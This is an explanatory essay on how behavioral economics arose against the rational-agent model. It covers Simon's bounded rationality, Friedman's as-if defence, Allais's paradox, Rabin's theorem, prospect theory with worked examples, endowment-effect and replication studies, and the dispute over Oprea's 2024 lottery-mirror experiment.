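# Rational-agent models and behavioral economics: what each leaves out about how people decide

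## The rational-agent model and how behavioral economics arose against it

The rational-agent model, which most economists of the later twentieth century used in their theories, describes a person who has consistent preferences, holds correct beliefs and chooses the best option available. Economists have used it to predict how much people buy, save, insure and invest, and to advise them on these decisions. Behavioral economics brings findings from psychology into economic models. In its present form it dates from about 1980, and its founders worked largely by collecting anomalies, or regular patterns in behavior that the rational-agent model does not predict.

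A normative model describes how people should decide, given their own goals, while a descriptive model describes how they do decide. The same equations can work well for one purpose and badly for the other. Much of the dispute over the rational-agent model comes from economists using it both to advise people and to predict what they will do.

### Four parts of a decision

Suppose a woman is moving to a new city and has a month to rent a flat. Her decision has four parts. She has options, which are the flats she knows about. She has a model of the world, which is her picture of what would follow from living in each flat, such as how long the rush-hour commute would take and whether the trains behind the building would keep her awake. She has an objective, which ranks those outcomes and weighs rent against space and quiet. And she has to search, meaning she must somehow get from the other three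 parts to a signed lease.

In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, wrote these elements as symbols. *A* is the set of all alternatives, and the person considers a smaller set within it. *S* is the set of possible outcomes, *V(s)* is the value the person puts on outcome *s*, and *P<sub>a</sub>(s)* is the probability that *s* follows if the person takes action *a*. The usual rule for choosing is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the products for each action to get what economists call its expected utility, and take the action with the highest expected utility.

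Suppose a flat by the railway is worth 10 to the woman if she sleeps through the trains and 2 if she doesn't, and she puts the chance of sleeping at 0.7. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. A quiet flat further out is worth 7 for certain, so she takes the one by the railway if she maximizes expected utility. Simon also listed a cautious rule that compares only the worst outcomes. Under that rule she takes the quiet flat, because the worst outcome there is 7 and the worst by the railway is 2. He counted both rules among the "classical" concepts of rationality, so we can't tell which flat a rational person would choose without knowing which rule she follows.

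The standard model makes a strong assumption about each part. She knows all her options, meaning every flat for rent in the city. Her model of the world can leave her unsure whether she will sleep, but her 0.7 has to be the right probability given what she could find out, and she has to revise it correctly when a neighbour tells her about the night freight. Her objective lets her rank any two flats (economists call such preferences complete), and her rankings are consistent, so if she prefers the first flat to the second and the second to the third, she prefers the first to the third. The calculations in her search take no time or effort, whether the city has eight flats or eight thousand.

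Richard Thaler, an economist at the University of Chicago, adds in *Behavioral Economics* (2016) that the rational agent has unlimited willpower, always choosing what is best over what is momentarily tempting, and is motivated mainly by self-interest. He is especially critical of the assumption that people can find the best option, because it ignores how hard the problem is. A bright six-year-old can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and almost nobody plays chess well, yet economists who assume optimal choice treat people as equally good at deciding how many eggs to buy and how much to save for retirement.

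Economists disagree about how much of this belongs to the model. In *Behavioral Economics*, Angner and Loewenstein (2006) distinguish a bare version from a fuller one. The bare version requires only that people's choices satisfy a few axioms of consistency, whatever they want. A woman who always picks the flat with the bluest door satisfies them. The fuller version adds assumptions that economists routinely make: people's probability estimates match the real probabilities, they care about their total wealth, and they discount the future the way financial markets do. Angner and Loewenstein observe that defenders tend to rely on the bare version and critics on the fuller one. An experiment that refutes the fuller version may not refute the bare axioms. But those axioms arguably predict nothing observable on their own, so an economist who defends only them gives up most of what made the model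 useful.

### From Adam Smith to the axioms

Simon and many later writers call this the "classical" model, which is confusing because the classical economists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries did not hold it. Adam Smith wrote that most people overrate their own abilities, that pain is nearly always sharper than the corresponding pleasure, and that a pleasure ten years away interests us little compared with one we can have today. Thaler reads these remarks as early statements of overconfidence, loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size) and present bias (giving extra weight to whatever happens now). Smith also noticed people ruining themselves to buy gadgets that were too little use to be worth carrying, and he thought that human nature includes a concern for the happiness of others. He made many of the same observations as behavioral economists, but Angner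 and Loewenstein point out that he did not have a theory of decision in the modern sense.

Psychology stayed in economics for another century and a half. William Stanley Jevons and other neoclassical economists of the late nineteenth century assumed that people seek pleasure and avoid pain, and by "utility" they meant something close to happiness. They could therefore judge a choice to be mistaken if, for example, a person failed to foresee how much they would enjoy something. A. C. Pigou wrote in 1920 that our "telescopic faculty" is defective and makes future pleasures seem smaller. Irving Fisher, whose theory of choice over time Thaler calls the first truly modern one, doubted that it described how people behave. He told of a farmer who never mended his leaky roof because he could not do it in the rain and it did not leak in dry weather.

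The weak point of this older economics was that its evidence came mostly from introspection. John Cairnes thought this gave economists an advantage, because by looking into their own minds they could begin where physicists arrive only after ages of research. In 1938 T. W. Hutchison replied that it was a pity this enormous head start had produced no considerable body of reliable predictions.

Between the mid-1930s and the mid-1950s, economists separated utility from pleasure. Lionel Robbins, John Hicks, Paul Samuelson and others were influenced by behaviorism, the school of psychology that admitted only observable behavior as evidence. They started from preferences and left the reasons for them to psychologists. Utility became a number that represents a person's ranking of the options. Saying that the railway flat had more utility for the woman than the quiet one now meant only that she preferred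 it. The new theory covered any motive, and it no longer depended on a doubtful psychology of pleasure.

According to Angner and Loewenstein, when economists dropped psychology they also lost any account of how people deliberate, any reason why preferences should be consistent, and any vocabulary for mistakes. The theory classes a person's choices as rational if they are consistent, and if welfare means getting what one prefers, every voluntary choice improves the chooser's welfare, at least as the chooser sees it beforehand. Thaler conjectures that models of rational behavior spread because they were the easiest to solve. The two accounts fit together well enough, since scruples about method explain why economists dropped psychology and ease of solution explains why they replaced it with optimization.

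The most important of the new axioms concerned risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as though maximizing expected utility. Thaler's Nobel lecture, published by his business school, Chicago Booth, illustrates one axiom by saying that a person who prefers an apple to an orange should prefer some chance of winning an apple to the same chance of winning an orange. The theorem does not show that anyone satisfies the axioms. Thaler urges his business students to choose by it, which is the normative reading, but the claim that people actually choose this way needs evidence.

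### Early objections and the as-if defence

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais presented a pair of choices between gambles on which many sensible people break one of the axioms of expected utility. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's leading advocates, broke it too. Savage thought it over, decided he had made a mistake and changed his answers, treating the theory as a standard for how people should choose. Allais thought the axiom was at fault. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg showed that people would rather bet on an urn whose mix of colours they know than on one whose mix they don't, in a pattern that no single set of probabilities can explain.

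Neither result had much effect on the profession. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) gives a general reason: scientists keep an entrenched theory despite much contrary evidence until an alternative is ready to replace it.

Simon had been trying to build that alternative since the 1930s, starting with a study of playgrounds in Milwaukee, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's recreation grounds together. The two agency heads seemed to agree on what the programme was for, yet they fought constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. Simon had learned from economics books that they should compare what the last dollar achieved in each use and shift money until the two were equal. He concluded that they couldn't, because nobody had a measure of what a dollar achieved. The two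 men also had different models of the world, which led to their dispute. One saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the other saw it as a place for children to play with adult guidance. In a later study with Dearborn, Simon had executives read the same business case and name the company's main problem. Sales executives mostly named a sales problem, and manufacturing executives named one of internal organization.

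Simon drew the idea of bounded rationality, choice under limited knowledge, time and computing power, from such cases. People look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one, and he called this satisficing.

Meanwhile, other economists were arguing about how firms make decisions. Richard Lester of Princeton had asked business owners how they decided on output and hiring, and in 1946 he reported that their answers did not resemble the textbook calculation of marginal cost and marginal revenue. Fritz Machlup replied that owners who could not state the calculation might still come close to its result by intuition. Milton Friedman turned this reply into a general doctrine in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics".

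Friedman argued that every useful theory leaves things out, so its assumptions are all false as full descriptions. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum predicts very well how long a compact ball takes to drop from a roof, but it is far off for a feather. One has to test the formula to learn which objects it works for, because measuring the air pressure does not show this. Similarly, an observer could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion, though no player does. Friedman held that firms likewise behave *as if* they knew their cost and demand curves and maximized returns. He expected this because firms that stray far from the maximum lose money and shrink, while firms that reach it, even by luck, grow. He concluded that criticizing the assumptions matters little until the critic produces a theory that predicts better.

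The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, regards the essay as so ambiguous and inconsistent that readers can draw several different methodologies from it. Simon criticized its central example. He argued that the vacuum formula works for the ball because air resistance hardly matters there, so the theory predicts well only where its assumption is nearly true. He also saw no reason to count only predictions about markets. Economists can observe people as they decide, and a theory that gets those decisions wrong has made a false prediction.

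Simon also argued that correctly predicting market behavior is weak evidence for the rational model, because many different theories can do it. His best example came from Gary Becker, who firmly supported the model. Suppose a thousand households each have 12 dollars for apples and bread and divide the money at random. On average they spend 6 dollars on apples, which buys six apples at a dollar each but only three at two dollars. Demand falls as the price rises, as textbook theory predicts, even though no household has maximized anything. Simon's second example was the pay of top executives, which rises in a regular way with company size. This pattern would arise if, by custom, each boss earned a fixed multiple of what the people directly below earn, since bigger companies have more layers of management. To get the same result from profit maximization, economists had to add special assumptions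 about how managerial talent is distributed.

Thaler objects to Friedman's billiard player because the player is an expert, while economists mean their theories to cover everybody. The theory of saving over a lifetime, for example, is meant to apply to people without business degrees too. Even experts fail to optimize when the problem is hard enough. If both sides played chess perfectly, every game would end the same way, but grandmasters' games end in wins for white, wins for black and draws.

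Friedman's survival argument also applies less widely than his essay suggests. It has some force for firms in competitive markets, but a household that saves too little for old age doesn't disappear from the data as a bankrupt firm does. It is only poorer than it might have been. Still, his demand for a rival theory with better predictions was reasonable, and in the 1950s and 1960s nobody offered one that economists could easily use.

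### Why predictable error mattered

Most economists could live with bounded rationality. They granted that people make errors, assumed the errors were random, and added an error term. Suppose the commute from an outlying district takes 40 minutes. If half the new tenants guess 30 and half guess 50, some pay too much for flats there and some too little, but total demand comes out about where it would if everyone knew the truth. The economist's forecast survives even though hardly any individual fits the model. (This needs an average to work on. In an auction, where the highest bidder wins, the person who overestimates most gets the prize, and random errors do not wash out.)

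Now suppose everyone views flats on a Sunday and judges the commute by Sunday traffic. They all guess 30 minutes, so adding more tenants does not correct the error, and rents in the outlying district stay too high. An economist who knows about the Sunday viewings can predict the direction of the rational-agent model's error.

In a 1974 paper in *Science*, the Israeli psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge probabilities with heuristics, simple rules that usually work well but fail in predictable ways. One such rule is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most Americans think gun homicides outnumber gun suicides because homicides get more publicity, but suicides are nearly twice as common.

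Another of their demonstrations, which Thaler retells, bears on the as-if defence. The subjects faced two decisions at once. In one, 84 percent took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87 percent took a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When the experimenters did this arithmetic beforehand and offered another group the two combined gambles, everyone chose the better one. So people accept the standard when they can see how it applies, but most violate it when they can't, which fits the view that the rational model is good advice but a bad description of how people decide.

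By 1978 Simon was citing evidence against Friedman from Kahneman and Tversky's early experiments and from Howard Kunreuther and colleagues' studies of who buys flood insurance. Economists had claimed only that people choose as if they had gone through the calculations, and these results showed that people often do not.

As a graduate student at the University of Rochester, Thaler kept a list of stories about behavior that did not fit the rational-agent model. When he removed a bowl of cashews before dinner, his guests, who were all economists, thanked him, although in the model an extra option can never hurt. His department head would drink an old bottle of wine that he could have sold for $100 but had a rule against paying more than $30 for any bottle, so he apparently valued the wine at both more and less than $100. A friend who had free tickets to a basketball game stayed home because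 of a snowstorm and remarked that they would have gone if they had paid. Thaler did not know what to do with the list until he read Kahneman and Tversky and saw that departures from the model could follow regular patterns. He published his first paper on the subject in 1980 and later brought such findings to a wider audience of economists through his "Anomalies" column in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

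Many economists answered that the early evidence came from hypothetical questions, asked once, with no money at stake. They expected the anomalies to disappear if the stakes were higher and people could learn from their mistakes. Thaler replied that people get less practice at high-stakes decisions. Households buy milk twice a week and become good at it, but they choose a house, a career or a spouse a few times at most. This is a strong answer for households but a weaker one for professionals who risk large sums every day, which is one reason the argument later moved to financial markets.

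### The old and the new behavioral economics

The term "behavioral economics" is older than the research programme it now names. According to Svorenčík and Truc, in *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications*, George Katona was using it by 1947. Katona, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, surveyed consumers about their expectations, and today's measures of consumer confidence descend from that work. The National Academies' *Development of Behavioral Economics* (2023) also dates the term's first use to the 1940s, and Angner and Loewenstein find it in print by 1958.

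Historians distinguish an "old" behavioral economics, that of Katona, Simon and several other groups, from a "new" one that grew from the work of Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler. The new one was not simply a continuation of the old. Svorenčík and Truc describe four programmes at Michigan alone in the 1950s and 1960s that joined psychology to economics and had little to do with one another. Kahneman and Tversky's approach owed more to two of these, the laboratories of Ward Edwards and Clyde Coombs, than to a third, Katona's surveys.

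For a while in the 1980s, the label "behavioral economics" covered both Simon's line of work and Kahneman and Tversky's. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation meant to support both when it set up a programme in 1984, but within a year the second had become dominant. A survey of the field from the same year records its members arguing over whether to "chip away" at mainstream economics or add to it. The old school tended towards specialist journals and open opposition, while the new school published in the leading economics journals, using mathematical terms familiar to economists. Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, their model of risky choice, in *Econometrica* in 1979. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought the lack of a formal approach like this had held back Simon's work for years.

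The two schools also had different aims. Simon wanted to replace optimization, and used the word "replace" in 1955 and again in 1978. Kahneman, looking back on his research with Tversky, called the rational-agent model "our starting point and the main source of our null hypotheses", and their papers measured how far people depart from it. Thaler also keeps the model. He argues that economists went wrong by using one theory of optimal choice both as a standard and to predict behavior, and that they should keep it as the standard while building separate theories for prediction. He describes prospect theory and his own model of self-control as minimal departures from the existing theory.

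Simon thought that the standard itself needed changing. When George Stigler added the cost of search to the maximizing model in 1961, Simon objected that this gave the chooser still more to compute. To know whether a ninth viewing is worth her Saturday, the woman looking for a flat would need to know how good the flats she hasn't seen are likely to be. Simon thought it was poor advice to tell people to do something they couldn't work out. With Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, he had developed a rule for setting a company's production and stocks when sales fluctuate. They assumed quadratic costs, which reduced the problem to a simple formula that needed only a forecast of average sales. The rule was optimal for the simplified company and might be good enough for the real one. Muth then used the same special case as the basis for rational expectations, the hypothesis that people's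 forecasts are as good as those of the economist's own theory. Simon thought a good theory of how people should decide would be similar to a good theory of how they do decide, since both have to take account of what people can work out.

Behavioral economists kept the rational-agent model as their benchmark, which gave them exact predictions to test and an audience that understood the tests. This choice also shaped what the tests could find. In the problem with the two gambles, the experimenters listed every option and its probabilities, so subjects did not have to work out what they could do or what might follow. Prospect theory changes how a person values the outcomes and weighs the odds, but the person still chooses the option that scores highest. Simon's two managers in Milwaukee, who could not agree on what a playground was, had no list of options or odds.

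## Choosing between risks

The case against the rational-agent model started with choices between gambles with stated odds, because people making these choices only have to weigh the outcomes. If the model describes behavior anywhere, it should do so there.

### The axiom that Allais's gambles break

Take a gamble with outcomes *x<sub>1</sub>* to *x<sub>n</sub>* and probabilities *p<sub>1</sub>* to *p<sub>n</sub>*. Its expected utility is

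*U = p<sub>1</sub>u(x<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>u(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + p<sub>n</sub>u(x<sub>n</sub>)*

where *u(x)* is the utility of outcome *x*. As Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, point out, economists usually add two assumptions. They apply *u* to a person's total wealth, so someone with wealth *w* compares *u(w)* with the expected utility of *w* plus the winnings or losses. They also assume that *u* is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Someone with a concave *u* takes $50 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

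The derivation of the formula depends mainly on the independence axiom. If a person prefers B to A, independence requires her to prefer a gamble that gives B with probability *p*, and some third thing C otherwise, to one that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. (In Thaler's case of the apple and the orange, C was nothing.) The argument for the axiom is that C turns up in the same circumstances whichever gamble she picks, so it can't be a reason for picking either. In the formula, the C term appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

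Allais's gambles separate people from this axiom. Kahneman and Tversky ran a version with moderate sums on 72 people in Israel, where the median family took home about 3,000 pounds a month. It is easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 | 18% |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 82% |
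| C | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 17% |

Each person chose between A and B, and separately between C and D. On the first 34 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. The other 66 tickets pay 2,400 in both A and B and nothing in both C and D, so under the independence axiom they should not affect either choice. Anyone who picks B should therefore pick D, but 61 percent of the subjects picked both B and C.

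No utility function *u* fits both preferences. With *u(0)* set to 0, preferring B to A means that *u(2,400)* is greater than 0.33*u(2,500)* + 0.66*u(2,400)*, which simplifies to 0.34*u(2,400)* > 0.33*u(2,500)*. Preferring C to D means the reverse. Assuming the person is more or less risk averse doesn't help, because the two inequalities contradict each other for any values of *u*.

Certainty seems to make gains more attractive and losses more painful. When Kahneman and Tversky offered subjects 3,000 for sure or an 80 percent chance of 4,000, 80 percent took the sure gain. When the choice was between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000, 92 percent took the gamble. A preference for high averages and low variability could explain the first result but not the second, because the gamble has both a worse average and greater variability than the sure loss.

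These answers concerned imaginary money, and most of the subjects were students. But Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a similar pair of choices to 156 money managers. The payoffs depended on the next day's move in the Dow Jones index, and 53 percent of the managers violated independence. Among 98 Stanford students betting on a football game, one in ten of whom played a choice for real money, 46 percent did so.

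### Rabin's theorem

The economist Matthew Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, found that expected utility also has trouble with its most ordinary use, explaining why people turn down small bets. This is a reason to doubt that the theory is a fair approximation that goes wrong mainly close to certainty.

Many people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Rabin proved that if a person who maximizes the expected utility of wealth, with a concave utility function, would refuse this bet at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

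The proof takes only arithmetic. If losing $100 would lower her utility by one unit, her refusal of the bet means that gaining $110 would raise it by at most one unit. Since later dollars are worth less to her than earlier ones, the last $100 of that $110 is worth at most 10/11 of a unit. If she were $110 richer, she would still refuse the bet, so the next $110 is worth no more than the $100 she would be risking, which is worth at most 10/11 of a unit. The $110 after that is worth at most (10/11)² of a unit, and so on. The series 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … adds up to 11, so no prize, however large, is worth more than 11 units.

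By the same reasoning, losses lower her utility by more and more as they add up. Her first two $100 losses lower it by at least 1 unit each, the next two by at least 1.1 each, and the next two by at least 1.21 each. Ten of them lower it by at least 12.2 units. The prize is worth at most 11 units, so she turns down the bet.

The assumption that she refuses at every level of wealth looks strong, but Rabin showed that he could relax it. Suppose a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000, and assume nothing about their attitudes above that. At a wealth of $340,000 they must refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

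In defense of the theory, James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj (2006) argue in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* that the axioms of expected utility don't specify what *u* measures. If an economist applies it to the income from a bet instead of to final wealth, Rabin's chain of reasoning can't begin. This is the retreat from the fuller model to the bare one that Angner and Loewenstein noticed. It saves the axioms from Rabin, though not from Allais, but it requires accepting that a person evaluates the same final wealth differently depending on where they started, which is the first step of prospect theory.

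### Prospect theory, step by step

Prospect theory divides a choice into two phases. In the framing phase, a person forms a picture of the options and settles on a reference point, the level that separates gains from losses. In the valuation phase, they score each option and choose the one with the highest score.

The scoring uses two functions. The value function turns a gain or loss of *x* dollars into a number. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version is

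*v(x) = x<sup>α</sup>* for gains, and *v(x) = −λ(−x)<sup>β</sup>* for losses.

With *α* and *β* below 1, each extra dollar matters less the further it lies from the reference point, so the curve is concave for gains and convex for losses. *λ* measures loss aversion. If *λ* is 2, losing $100 hurts twice as much as winning $100 pleases.

The weighting function replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight:

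*w(p) = p<sup>γ</sup> / (p<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>1/γ</sup>*

For losses, the parameter *δ* replaces *γ*. When either parameter is 1, the weight equals the probability. When it is below 1, the function overweights small probabilities, underweights moderate and large ones, and is steepest near probabilities of 0 and 1.

To estimate these numbers, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble and a series of sure amounts, and the student marked which amounts they preferred to the gamble. The amount at which they switched was the gamble's cash equivalent. The median estimates were 0.88 for *α* and *β*, 2.25 for *λ*, 0.61 for *γ* and 0.69 for *δ*.

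With *γ* at 0.61, a 1 percent chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5 percent, a 50 percent chance gets 42 percent, and a 99 percent chance gets only 91 percent. The last percentage point before certainty therefore adds nearly nine points of weight, and Allais's gambles depend on this jump. For the Israeli problem, the formulas score A about 8 percent below B and C about 2 percent above D, which matches both majority choices.

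It also produces what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern, visible in the students' median cash equivalents for gambles over $100:

| | 5 percent chance | 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | as good as $14 for sure (average: $5) | as good as $78 for sure (average: $95) |
| Losing $100 | as bad as a sure loss of $8 (average: $5) | as bad as a sure loss of $84 (average: $95) |

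People like long shots and dislike small chances of disaster, so the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. They play safe with probable gains and take chances to escape probable losses. In one experiment, 22 of 25 students showed all four tendencies. But their answers were noisy, and when they valued the same gamble in different sessions, the average correlation was only 0.55. The experimenters also found no general trait of caution, since a student's caution about likely gains was almost no help in predicting how they would treat likely losses.

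The 1979 theory weighted each probability separately, so with gambles that had several outcomes, it allowed a person to prefer a gamble that was worse in every respect. In the 1992 version, the weight on an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. Suppose a die pays $2, $4 or $6 when it lands on that number, and nothing on an odd roll. The weight on $6 is *w(1/6)*. The weight on $4 is *w(1/3) − w(1/6)*, the extra weight from going from a 1/6 chance of winning $6 to a 1/3 chance of winning at least $4.

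Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that the repaired theory could no longer explain why people sometimes choose the worse gamble when its inferiority is hard to see. In *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) found that people still made such choices after being trained to compare gambles branch by branch.

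### One bet under both theories

If the woman offered an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 has $50,000 and a standard concave utility function, the natural logarithm of wealth, her expected utility from taking the bet is ½ ln(50,110) + ½ ln(49,900), which equals the utility of having $50,004.89. The bet is worth $4.89 to her, 11 cents less than its average gain of $5, so she takes it. As Rabin's argument implies, a utility function that produces sensible behavior over large sums is almost a straight line over small ones, so it predicts almost no caution about small bets.

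Prospect theory does not include her wealth in the calculation. With the 1992 estimates, winning $110 has a value of 110<sup>0.88</sup> = 62.6 and a weight of 0.42, which contributes 26.3. Losing $100 has a value of −2.25 × 100<sup>0.88</sup> = −129.5 and a weight of 0.45, which contributes −58.8. The total is −32.5, less than the zero she gets by declining, so she turns down the bet.

She avoids Rabin's absurdity because her caution comes from a kink at the reference point, not from curvature that compounds as the stakes grow. By the same formulas, she needs a prize of about $274 to risk $100, and about $2,740 to risk $1,000. Both figures are too high. When Tversky and Kahneman asked their students how large a gain would make up for an even chance of losing $100, the median answer was $202. Each parameter is a median estimated separately, so together they need not fit every answer. It is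 safer to treat "about twice" as the finding than 2.25.

### Mugs, replications and the size of loss aversion

Loss aversion should show up without any gambling, because giving up something one owns is a loss. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to a random half of a class of 44 Cornell students and let the students trade them for money. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about 11 of the 22 should have changed hands. Over four rounds, the students traded only 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs. The median owner wanted about $5.25, while the median buyer would pay at most $2.75. The same students had just traded tokens with a fixed cash value as theory predicts, so they evidently understood how to trade.

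In another of their experiments, the median seller asked $7.12 for a mug, while the median buyer offered $2.87. A third group, the choosers, had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Choosers and sellers faced the same final outcomes, a mug or cash. But the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12, close to the buyers' offer, so owning a mug for a few minutes had more than doubled the value people placed on it.

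This endowment effect depends on procedure and experience more than early accounts suggested. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) trained their subjects in the pricing method, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices for mugs disappeared. John List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles of similar value and let them swap it for the other. Because the collectibles were assigned at random, about half of the people should have wanted to swap. Around 45 percent of dealers did, but only about 23 percent of ordinary collectors. So loss aversion, if that is what holds collectors back, fades in people who treat the goods as stock to sell.

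The evidence is stronger for the 1979 gambles. Other researchers had supported the ideas in many ways, but IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reported that nobody had directly replicated the original paper before. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated the gambles with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing little beyond the currency. The results held for 94 percent of the items, though often with smaller majorities than in 1979. They also held for 12 of the 13 contrasts between problems on which the theory rests. This is good evidence that the choices are real and not peculiar to Israeli students. But replicating a majority choice is a modest test, because it does not measure how much of the variation in people's choices the theory predicts.

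Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai, Ferdinand Vieider and Colin Camerer (2024) gathered 607 estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient *λ* from 150 articles. The average was 1.96, with a 95 percent interval from 1.82 to 2.10, and few features of the studies made much difference to it. This establishes the size of the coefficient fairly well but not what it measures, since any process that makes people demand $200 to risk $100 will produce a *λ* of about 2.

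### What the theory doesn't specify

Prospect theory defines gains and losses relative to a reference point, but it has no rule for finding that point. Suppose the woman looking for a flat pays $900 a month now, budgeted $1,000 for the new city, and has a friend there who pays $1,200. A rent of $1,050 is a loss compared with her current rent or her budget, but a gain compared with her friend's rent. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1992 that they had no formal theory of framing, although they knew a good deal about what influences it.

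The best-known attempt to define the reference point, by Botond Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), takes it to be what the person recently expected to happen. This makes the theory testable in principle, but the economist then has to know what she expected, which depends on her model of the world.

Experimenters can move the reference point by rewording a problem. In Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example, a disease threatens 600 people. Most subjects preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone, but when the experimenters described the same programmes by the number who would die, most preferred the gamble. One objection is that "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and readers may not assume that they die. Michael DeKay has tested this objection repeatedly. According to FORRT's *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result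 Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, an entry in a database of replications, a 2026 experiment with 1,697 people found that the framing effect persists when both versions describe every option in full, so incomplete wording explains only part of it.

The theory also has no rule for how many decisions a person considers together. Suppose someone counts losses two and a half times as heavily as gains and doesn't distort probabilities. An even chance of losing $100 or winning $200 scores ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so she refuses it. Two such bets together give a quarter chance of losing $200, a half chance of winning $100 and a quarter chance of winning $400, which scores −125 + 50 + 100 = +25. She should therefore accept both bets if she considers them together, but refuse each if she considers them one at a time.

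Economists call the second habit myopic loss aversion, and they have long disagreed about whether it comes from seeing results too often or from deciding too often. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) varied the two separately in two studies and found that the frequency of decisions was responsible. An investor could therefore check a portfolio every day and still be willing to hold risky assets, as long as they could not change it each time.

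### Lotteries without risk

A third gap is the difficulty of judging a gamble. Both theories assume that people can tell what a gamble is worth to them. An experiment published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024 challenged this assumption and set off a lively dispute.

In Oprea (2024), *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, subjects valued sets of 100 boxes with money in them. One set had 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In one condition, the computer opened a box at random and paid its contents, so the set was an ordinary lottery with a 90 percent chance of $25. In the other, the computer paid the average of all 100 boxes, so the same set paid $22.50 for certain. Oprea calls this a "deterministic mirror" of the lottery. A mirror carries no risk, so risk preferences can't affect its value, and anyone who prices this one at something other than $22.50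 gives up money.

Subjects valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. Half the subjects started with the lotteries and half with the mirrors. Ten of the lotteries offered a 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent chance of winning or losing $25. The other two measured loss aversion, and for these the subjects said how large a gain would make up for an even chance of losing $10 or $15. For most tasks, they went down a list of sure amounts and marked where they would switch from the boxes to the cash. The main run had 184 people recruited online, and the whole study had 673.

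The fourfold pattern was about 97 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Subjects overvalued 10 percent of $25 and undervalued 90 percent of $25, although no probabilities were involved. Loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong in the mirrors, even though a subject choosing sensibly could not lose anything. Subjects who deviated more in lotteries also tended to make larger errors in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 percent of subjects behaved as a pure theory of risk preference predicts, showing the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

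Oprea concluded that the classic anomalies arise largely because lotteries are hard to value and people fall back on shortcuts. He found that switching from price lists to another standard method of eliciting values changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. Simplifying the arithmetic changed little, so he attributes the shortcuts to the effort of setting up the problem.

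### Were the subjects confused?

Early in 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data. Before the tasks, each subject had answered four multiple-choice questions about how a lottery paid and four about how a mirror paid. Simonsohn wrote on the blog Data Colada that 75 percent of the subjects got at least one question wrong. Among the other 25 percent, the median subject valued mirrors at exactly what the mirrors paid and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

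The critics' second sign of confusion was that about 21 percent of Oprea's subjects gave incoherent answers, such as paying more for 10 percent of $25 than for 90 percent of it, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies. Even the subjects who made no mistakes in the questions were incoherent 12 percent of the time. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) reports that 55 percent priced 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. The 21 and 55 percent figures are so far apart that they must be based on different ways of counting, but both point to a lot of noise.

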